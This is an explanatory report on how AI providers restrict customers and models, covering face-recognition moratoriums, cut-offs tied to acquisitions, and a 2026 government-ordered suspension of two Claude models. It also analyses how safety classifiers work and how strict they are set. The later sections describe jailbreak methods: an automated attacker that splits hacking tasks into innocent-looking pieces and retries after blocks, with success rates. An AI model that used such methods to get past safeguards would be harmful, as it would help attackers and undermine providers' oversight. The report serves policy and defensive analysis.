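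Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether the company had blocked the FBI from using the face functions, and whether local police could access those functions through the FBI. Amazon's spokesperson answered none of these questions directly. The spokesperson said that the moratorium concerned police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, that it was "false" to suggest Amazon had relaxed it, and that nothing in the Justice Department's list indicated a violation. The FBI declined to comment.

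On the public evidence, Amazon is right that nobody has shown a breach. Searching seized videos for guns isn't face comparison. Even if the FBI did compare faces, it might not count as a police department under Amazon's terms, and a search for a missing person would be exempt whoever made it.

The definition still has a gap. Amazon's stated aim was to give Congress time to legislate, and the main bill would have limited face recognition by federal officers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*. A pause for that purpose makes little sense if it doesn't cover the largest federal investigative agency. Another clause in Amazon's terms adds to the doubt by requiring law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose publicly how they use facial recognition systems, which suggests that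 Amazon expected some of them to be using such systems.

Amazon could have cleared up most of this without revealing anything about an investigation. Rekognition has separate functions for finding objects, detecting faces and comparing faces, and every request arrives under a customer's account. Amazon can therefore tell whether an FBI account has ever compared two faces, and could refuse such requests. Its documentation says customers need permission to call each function, but a customer's own administrator normally grants it, so the requirement doesn't show that Amazon has blocked anything. Amazon limited the ban to criminal investigations, which it could hardly identify from its own records because a request doesn't show why the customer sent it.

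The public learned about Project Tyr from a list the government published, not from Amazon. A local police department that publishes no such list could use Rekognition for years without anyone outside noticing.

### What IBM and Microsoft sold afterwards

Two days before Amazon acted, IBM had told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition software. Dropping a product for everyone avoids the problem of identifying police customers, but the words "general purpose" did not rule out a system built for one client. In August 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 position. That may have been literally true, but people who had read the letter as ending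 IBM's work on facial recognition for police had reason to feel misled.

Microsoft defined its ban by customer. A day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to police departments in the United States until there was a national law. The ban applies whatever a department wants the software for, so Microsoft doesn't have to work out the intended use. Microsoft later limited face recognition to customers with an account team, which also gives it a reasonable idea of who is using it.

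Microsoft has since extended the ban to a newer product. In May 2024, TechCrunch reported that Microsoft had banned U.S. police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which resells OpenAI's models, for face recognition. For police elsewhere, the new terms banned only real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft therefore kept its earlier promise but could still sell face recognition to foreign police. As with Amazon's terms, it is unclear whether "police departments" includes federal agencies.

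None of the three companies could stop police from buying elsewhere. Detroit's police had used a system from another supplier, DataWorks Plus, since 2017. Biometric Update reported that they used face recognition in 117 investigations in 2020, the year of the moratoriums. For a force like that, s was close to 1. The ACLU therefore wanted legislatures to end police use "regardless which company is selling it". By May 2021 it could list more than a dozen cities and two states, Virginia and Vermont, that had prohibited it.

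### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He cited Microsoft's rule against supplying technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported on August 6 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

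In May 2025, after an earlier review of the Israeli military's use of its products, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers do on their own servers. The August report concerned data in Microsoft's own data centers, but the company didn't read that data because it promises customers privacy. Smith said the second review relied on Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

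Cloud companies struggle to enforce their terms because they can't easily see what their customers store. A company knows how much storage a customer rents and which AI services it pays for, but those records don't show whether the files are intercepted calls or recordings from a customer service line. If the company inspected everyone's files to find out, banks and hospitals would leave. It therefore tends to learn about the worst uses from journalists, whistleblowers or courts, after the misuse has gone on for some time.

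Once Microsoft had the evidence, it was able to disable particular subscriptions and leave the ministry's other services running, including cybersecurity work. But by then seven weeks had passed since the Guardian's report. The newspaper's sources said the unit had moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did little to stop it. Ending its part may be reason enough to act, but it should not be counted in the formula for harm averted.

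### Anthropic and Windsurf

Providers have also restricted customers because of who owned them or was expected to buy them. Windsurf made a code editor in which developers could use Claude and other models. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly close to buying Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

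Kaplan did not claim that Windsurf had broken a rule or that anyone was in danger, so the case is unusually easy to interpret. It also shows the risk of acting before an acquisition is complete. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Claude returned to the editor. In the meantime, developers had lost direct access, though they could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

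### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. OpenAI waited until its rival closed the deal on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of November 12.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel within a limited time if the other gets a new owner. A provider with such a clause can cancel without proving misuse, but it has to decide before it has seen how the new owner behaves. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about two and a half months. It also said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, which was about to come out.

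OpenAI gave two reasons for distrusting SpaceX. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, in violation of OpenAI's terms. This technique, called distillation, lets a company copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights.

IDC, a market research firm, notes in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that no one accused Cursor itself of wrongdoing. IDC explains that Cursor's new ownership mattered because its users generate a large stream of OpenAI answers to difficult programming problems, which SpaceX could have used to train its own model, Grok. OpenAI cited Musk's testimony rather than its own monitoring, which suggests that distillation is hard to prove from a provider's logs alone.

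Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell played down the loss, saying OpenAI's models handled about 5% of the editor's traffic. But he also complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

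The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the revenue OpenAI stood to lose. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026) summarizes a WIRED report that OpenAI had valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualized revenue by the spring, and that Cursor had been among its five largest customers at the start of the year. If every model on Cursor cost the same to use, a 5% share worth $1 billion would imply spending of $20 billion a year on models, a third of what SpaceX paid for the company. Either OpenAI's share had fallen sharply since the spring, or its models cost far more per request than the others. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, replied that the volume of text a model handles does not indicate revenue, and asked Truell to show his math.

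### The routes OpenAI left open

OpenAI planned to stop selling to Cursor, but not to Cursor's users. Its help page for affected developers described three ways to keep using OpenAI's models in the editor.

A developer could enter a personal OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI directly, or install Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, as an extension. Developers who already got OpenAI's models through Amazon, Microsoft or a reseller such as OpenRouter could connect that account. OpenAI's page also said that a key or a reseller's account would work only for chat and agent tasks on the developer's own computer, not for autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or Cursor's automatic choice of model, all of which use models that Cursor supplies.

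These routes would leave an obvious gap in a ban meant to keep a dangerous capability from a customer. They make more sense if OpenAI wanted to know who was using its models. When Cursor is the customer, thousands of developers' requests reach OpenAI under one contract, whereas developers using individual keys each have their own contract with OpenAI. IDC expected individual contracts to make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the rules. Individual keys would do less to prevent distillation, because the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled.

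Developers had no say in any of this. Constantin observed that EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice since September 2025 and, from January 2027, will bar providers from charging them for the switch. But the rules don't protect a customer whose provider withdraws a service, and nobody has ruled on whether they cover model APIs. Cursor's users in Europe had only the notice in a contract between two other companies, and Cursor could have ended their access even before November 12.

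### What happened on November 12

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their answers, and that "important technical progress" by the two companies made it possible.

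Cursor's users therefore never lost the models they already had. Only the refusal to supply new ones took effect, and it lasted about three months. Developers who took the date in the notice seriously may still have rewritten automations or moved to another model unnecessarily. Those who waited were better off, as with Google's postponed retirements.

It is reasonable to think OpenAI was worried about how SpaceX would use its technology. OpenAI expected Astra to have serious hacking abilities and wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for the model. Withholding Astra at once while leaving older models in place fits that concern, as does the new agreement if its protections are substantial. If OpenAI had simply wanted to hurt Cursor, it would have had little reason to give the maximum notice or to explain how to keep using its models there.

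However, the competitive motive explains more of the details. Neither of OpenAI's examples involved a cyberattack or any other danger to the public. Its rule against distillation mainly protects it from rivals, and Musk was a rival and a recent opponent in court. Removing OpenAI's models from Cursor would also have made Codex more attractive, which IDC saw as a reason for OpenAI to give up the revenue.

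Anthropic restricted Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it, but increased its support for Cursor after a competitor had bought it. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it had access to SpaceX's computing power. A provider applying a consistent rule about misuse by competitors would have treated the two editors more alike.

Musk's companies can't have built a new record of keeping contracts between August and December, so something other than trust must have changed. It may have been the technical protections, which could limit what SpaceX stores, or the price, or OpenAI's wish to keep one of its largest customers. OpenAI hasn't explained what the protections are or how it will check them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the threat to withdraw made SpaceX a safer customer or just got OpenAI a better deal.

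## Suspending a model for everyone

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic's customers had at most a few hours' notice before losing access to two models, compared with the roughly two and a half months OpenAI planned to give Cursor to leave. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order barring foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and it didn't restore general access until July 1.

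### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order.

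Accounts differ on how far the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic claims it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials had known about the plan and hadn't objected.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That makes its warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor, although Amazon also develops its own models.

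The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei's answer looks stubborn if the government had spent hours explaining the problem, but less so if it was asking him to switch off his company's main new product without an explanation.

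### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation requires, and that the government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before supplying either model to any foreign person or any destination abroad, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.

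Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a French engineer on a temporary visa in Boston couldn't use Fable 5. The letter's wording apparently also barred Americans abroad from using it.

The problem was worse for API customers. Anthropic can see which company's key is being used but not who is using it, and many of those companies have foreign staff and customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that the restriction could extend to foreign employees and contractors who used a model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. An American software company would therefore have had to check its users before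 Anthropic could safely keep supplying it.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might deny model access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### What would have allowed a narrower response

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organizations at more than 100. This test was more practical because the government vetted the employer, so Anthropic no longer had to find out where each user was born. Anthropic had already chosen its Mythos 5 partners individually, so if the two sides had agreed on a list before release, many of the American partners might never have lost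 access.

A list of this kind wouldn't work for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company could have prepared for a partial shutdown by offering identity checks in advance, so that verified Americans could keep using the model. It could also have built a switch that turned off only cybersecurity work, and it did something like this when it brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier.

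But a switch for cybersecurity alone wouldn't have satisfied the June 12 order, which applied to all requests, including harmless ones. The government also needed to prepare. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the government could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering any model that has them. Developers would then know before release what would trigger a restriction. Lutnick could also have delayed the order by two or three days, giving Anthropic time to separate at least its largest American customers from the rest.

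A ban limited to particular countries would have fitted the government's legal argument better. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns use by the military intelligence services of specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. However, Anthropic was already blocking access by foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so a narrower order might have changed little. Officials may have thought people were getting around those blocks. If so, people would have got around a nationality check too, because someone who can disguise their location can usually borrow an American's account.

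It's also unclear whether the government had the power to issue the order. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export if it doesn't transfer any technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

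The government's best reply is that access would let foreign rivals copy the models through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review's essay, this would probably not persuade a court. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks there is a stronger case for controlling individual answers that help someone build a cyberweapon, but the order covered the models as a whole. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. A provider facing immediate criminal penalties has to comply first and make such arguments later.

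### What customers lost

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had offered Fable 5 for three days. GitHub (2026) announced the suspension in a note above its launch post and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. Fable 5 also disappeared for some users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026).

Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites with AI agents, automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The company says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that its customers had no downtime and didn't have to change any code. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after the suspension until customers changed them back by hand. Cosmic was advertising its own service, and having no downtime doesn't mean the agents' work was equally good. Still, the example shows how little a suspension may disrupt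 a product with a fallback ready.

Opus 4.8, the fallback, returned an unusual number of errors for about an hour on June 17, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and again for about an hour on June 20, according to Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026). Anthropic gave no cause for either incident. Extra traffic from Fable 5's former users might have been responsible, but hosted models have trouble at other times too.

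Access returned sooner on some services than on others. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, found the model working on Amazon's service on July 1, but a second way of reaching it, Bedrock Mantle, still returned a 404 error. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026) reports that Mantle worked by July 5, but only for customers who changed a setting to share data with Anthropic. TraeAI (2026) reproduces GitHub's announcement that Copilot users had the model back on July 1. In an undated forum post, Google Cloud said only that the model would return "soon". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers got it back shortly after July 1.

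| Where customers used Fable 5 | Return |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API and apps | July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock, main route | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Mantle | By July 5 |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Soon after July 1, exact dates unclear |

Neither Anthropic nor its resellers seem to have published figures for lost revenue, broken products or customers who left for a rival. The disruption was probably modest, and far less than it would have been after a year on sale, because few developers could have built a product around the model in three days, as was also the case with Meta's Galactica.

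Cybersecurity teams probably lost more than ordinary developers. Mythos 5's partners were using it to find flaws before attackers did. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt defenders. American partners on the government's list waited two weeks for access, and others waited longer. On June 30, when Anthropic no longer needed a license for anyone, it said it was still coordinating with the government about extending access to its other partners, domestic and foreign.

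Foreign customers also learned that the US government could take away an American model overnight. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to do this undermined its own program for promoting AI exports. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on decisions in Washington. Lost foreign sales may turn out to be the largest cost of the suspension, but they are very hard to count because they would be contracts that buyers never signed.

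### The government's case

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain what those services might do with them.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness"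 had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

Concern about Chinese access may have been another reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials worried that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Semafor later connected this worry to a partner with close Chinese ties, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

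These reasons don't justify the same measures. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to suspend Mythos 5, since Mythos 5's partners already had abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Chinese access to Mythos would be a good reason to review the list of partners, but little reason to cut off an accountant in Lyon who uses Fable 5. Distrust of Anthropic might explain why the government acted so fast, but it isn't evidence that the model was dangerous.

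The government's case is best understood as an argument for caution. Anthropic itself ranked the model behind Fable 5's safeguards first at hacking. A company with a credible report that its safeguards had failed could reasonably have paused access over a weekend while both sides investigated, especially when the product was three days old and few customers depended on it.

The case for keeping the models off for almost three weeks depends on what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reported that it unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, which would easily justify a suspension. But Anthropic's tests found that the jailbreak enabled nothing that weaker models couldn't also do. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

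In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, but its view still makes the June 12 decision harder to defend.

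### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used commercial model. It says every safeguard is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard across the industry would halt all new releases. Anthropic had told customers at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. The US government, Britain's AISI and private firms had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

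This argument is convincing against a rule that any jailbreak requires a recall, but less so against a short pause, because nobody can tell on the first afternoon whether a jailbreak is narrow. Still, the government had set no end date and, by Anthropic's account, offered only verbal evidence, so Amodei had reason to fear that a pause would last.

Anthropic objected to the government using this power without a transparent process or an agreed technical standard, but not to the power itself. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to be able to block models that outside testers found too dangerous.

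Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with its contents. She considered the results ordinary defensive work that every AI model should support. The Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who found that an analysis of Amazon's research showed no risks beyond those other public models also present.

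Their agreement deserves some weight because they have to clean up after cyberattacks. But Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and many of the letter's signatories had probably not seen it. They also rely on tools like Fable 5 for their work. None of them could assess whatever the National Security Agency knew.

### What Anthropic agreed to do

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to three things. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes them. Anthropic announced further plans of its own the same day.

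| Undertaking | Basis |
|---|---|
| Look for security risks in the models and address them | Lutnick's letter |
| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Lutnick's letter |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Lutnick's letter |
| Block the reported jailbreak with a new classifier | Done before the controls ended; not among the three terms |
| Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's offer |
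| Report significant jailbreaks quickly and share threat reports before publishing them | Anthropic's offer, overlapping with the letter |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's offer |
| Help write a voluntary security standard for the industry | Anthropic's offer |
| Take jailbreak reports through a public program and monitor key reporting channels around the clock | Anthropic's offer |

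Only the commitments in the letter carry an explicit penalty. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. The classifier was probably a condition in practice, since Anthropic built it with the government while the models were off the market, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new safeguards as part of the agreement.

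Some of the conditions may have begun as offers. gmt8press' *Anthropic promises to deepen its cooperation with the White House* (2026), a brief report based on an anonymous source, says Anthropic had sent Lutnick a proposal for closer cooperation by June 18. Still, the offers aren't entirely voluntary. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's supposedly voluntary process.

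The three terms are also vague. Nobody could easily show that Anthropic had failed to look for risks or work with the government, so Lutnick's successor could find a breach almost at will or ignore a real one. A commitment to report a serious jailbreak within 24 hours, for example, would have been much easier to check.

### What an emergency procedure needs

A provider has to decide in advance who can order a suspension, and that person has to be reachable. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed on June 12 that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. If an officer on duty had held the authority to pause the model, as *Deployment corrections* recommended in 2023, there would have been no need to argue about whether Amodei could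 be reached.

The government needs a clear decision-maker too. Bessent handled the first warning, Lutnick signed the order, and White House officials negotiated alongside them. Kessler said there was no interagency review because the law doesn't require one for an "is informed" letter. Congress could require a technical body such as CAISI to give its opinion and an independent panel to review the decision within, say, a week, and a single official could still act within hours. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), House members called the action a significant new use of export controls, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models.

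Starting a suspension should require less evidence than continuing one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reported jailbreak is serious. If it is, a suspension would prevent $5 million of damage a day. The suspension costs customers $200,000 a day either way. The expected benefit is $500,000 a day, which exceeds the cost, so the provider should suspend the model even though the report is probably a false alarm. If three days of testing reduce the chance to 2%, the expected benefit falls to $100,000 a day, which is less than the cost, and the provider should restore the model. The provider needs to see the evidence for testing to reduce the uncertainty in this way, so a government that orders a suspension should hand over the report with the order, in confidence if necessary.

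Customers need to know which models have stopped, which still work and when they will hear more. Anthropic's statement on June 12 covered all three points, promising more details over the next 24 hours, but gave no date for the models' return. A distinct error message would also let a developer's software distinguish a suspended model from a retired one and move to a fallback. Automatic fallbacks don't suit every customer, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures before sending work to another model. A provider could therefore let each customer choose beforehand whether its requests move to an older model or stop.

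Finally, a suspension needs an end date. The June 12 order applied "until further notice". Lutnick withdrew it after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear why his department had changed its position. An order could instead expire after a week unless the government renewed it with a written finding and stated what the provider had to fix. An independent tester would then check the fix. The provider could restore access in stages, starting with customers it knows well, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The government could also avoid a suspension by imposing such limits before release. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved, before anyone else had built on it.

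## Limiting what a model in use will do

When Fable 5 returned from suspension on July 1, 2026, Anthropic blocked one more kind of request than before. A limit like this spares most customers the disruption of a shutdown. But the provider has to judge every request, and each mistake either helps an attacker or obstructs ordinary work.

### How the layers work

Developers start by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5, with no other safeguards, gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful requests across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, scored 96.9%. The classifiers did not raise the score, presumably because they target other subjects, mainly hacking, biology and chemistry.

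Training alone doesn't stop a persistent attacker. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and had it try to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns, and could split a task into innocent-looking pieces or back up and try again when blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

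Fable 5 did better because of its safety classifiers, which work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Both results are used to decide whether to block the conversation. The system flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a set of tasks that involved attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. But it took an average of 27 turns to flag them, and an attacker could keep whatever the model had produced by then.

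Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Britain's AISI needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced two jailbreaks, each for one simple task. Unlike real attackers, the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

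The effect of a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the API, the request fails by default and the developer's software receives a reason. Developers can write their own fallback or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically. A false alarm therefore gives an app user a somewhat weaker answer, but it can break the product of a developer who hasn't set up a fallback.

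OpenAI says it may also limit an account that sends many risky-looking requests by running extra checks on all the account's requests to certain models, including those unrelated to hacking or biology. The checks slow the answers down, and the customer can choose to retry with a weaker model.

The consequences for API developers are more serious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, too much suspicious traffic to its specialized hacking models can lead to a temporary loss of access, though customers who can't wait out a seven-day period can appeal. If the developer labels each end user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible. Otherwise, one user's traffic may cause the whole organization to lose access.

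### Choosing how strict to be

A classifier typically scores each request on how dangerous it looks, and the provider chooses the score above which to block. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Blocks scores above | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra dangerous request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
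| 90 | 40 | 500 | |
| 70 | 15 | 5,000 | 180 |
| 50 | 5 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 1 | 150,000 | 30,000 |

Even at the most lenient setting, 500 of the 560 blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are much more common. Each stricter setting catches fewer additional dangerous requests than the one before and blocks many more harmless ones.

Suppose a missed dangerous request does $1,000 of damage on average and a wrongly blocked one wastes 50 cents of somebody's time. Moving from 90 to 70 costs $90 for each extra dangerous request caught, far less than the damage it prevents. Moving from 70 to 50 costs $1,250 for each, which is more than the damage it prevents. But if a weaker model answers the blocked requests well enough to reduce the waste to 10 cents each, the move to 50 costs only $250 per dangerous request caught, so the provider can justify being stricter.

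The right setting also depends on how much harm a missed request could do. If missed requests could help someone make a biological weapon, and each caused $100,000 of damage on average, even the strictest setting in the table would be justified without any fallback.

A provider can also improve the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests without missing more of the dangerous ones. This takes longer than changing a threshold.

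### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", but it wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for a more precise classifier.

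The margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks. If the boundary is set well short of the dangerous requests, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it unlocks only something the provider blocked out of caution. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report was of this kind.

This reasoning works for jailbreaks that push slightly past the boundary. It works less well when an attacker splits an attack into pieces that each look like routine programming, as Anthropic's automated attacker did. Even a wide margin might not cover those requests, so Anthropic would have to catch them by analyzing patterns of use over time.

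The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't show how often the classifier would block a new technique.

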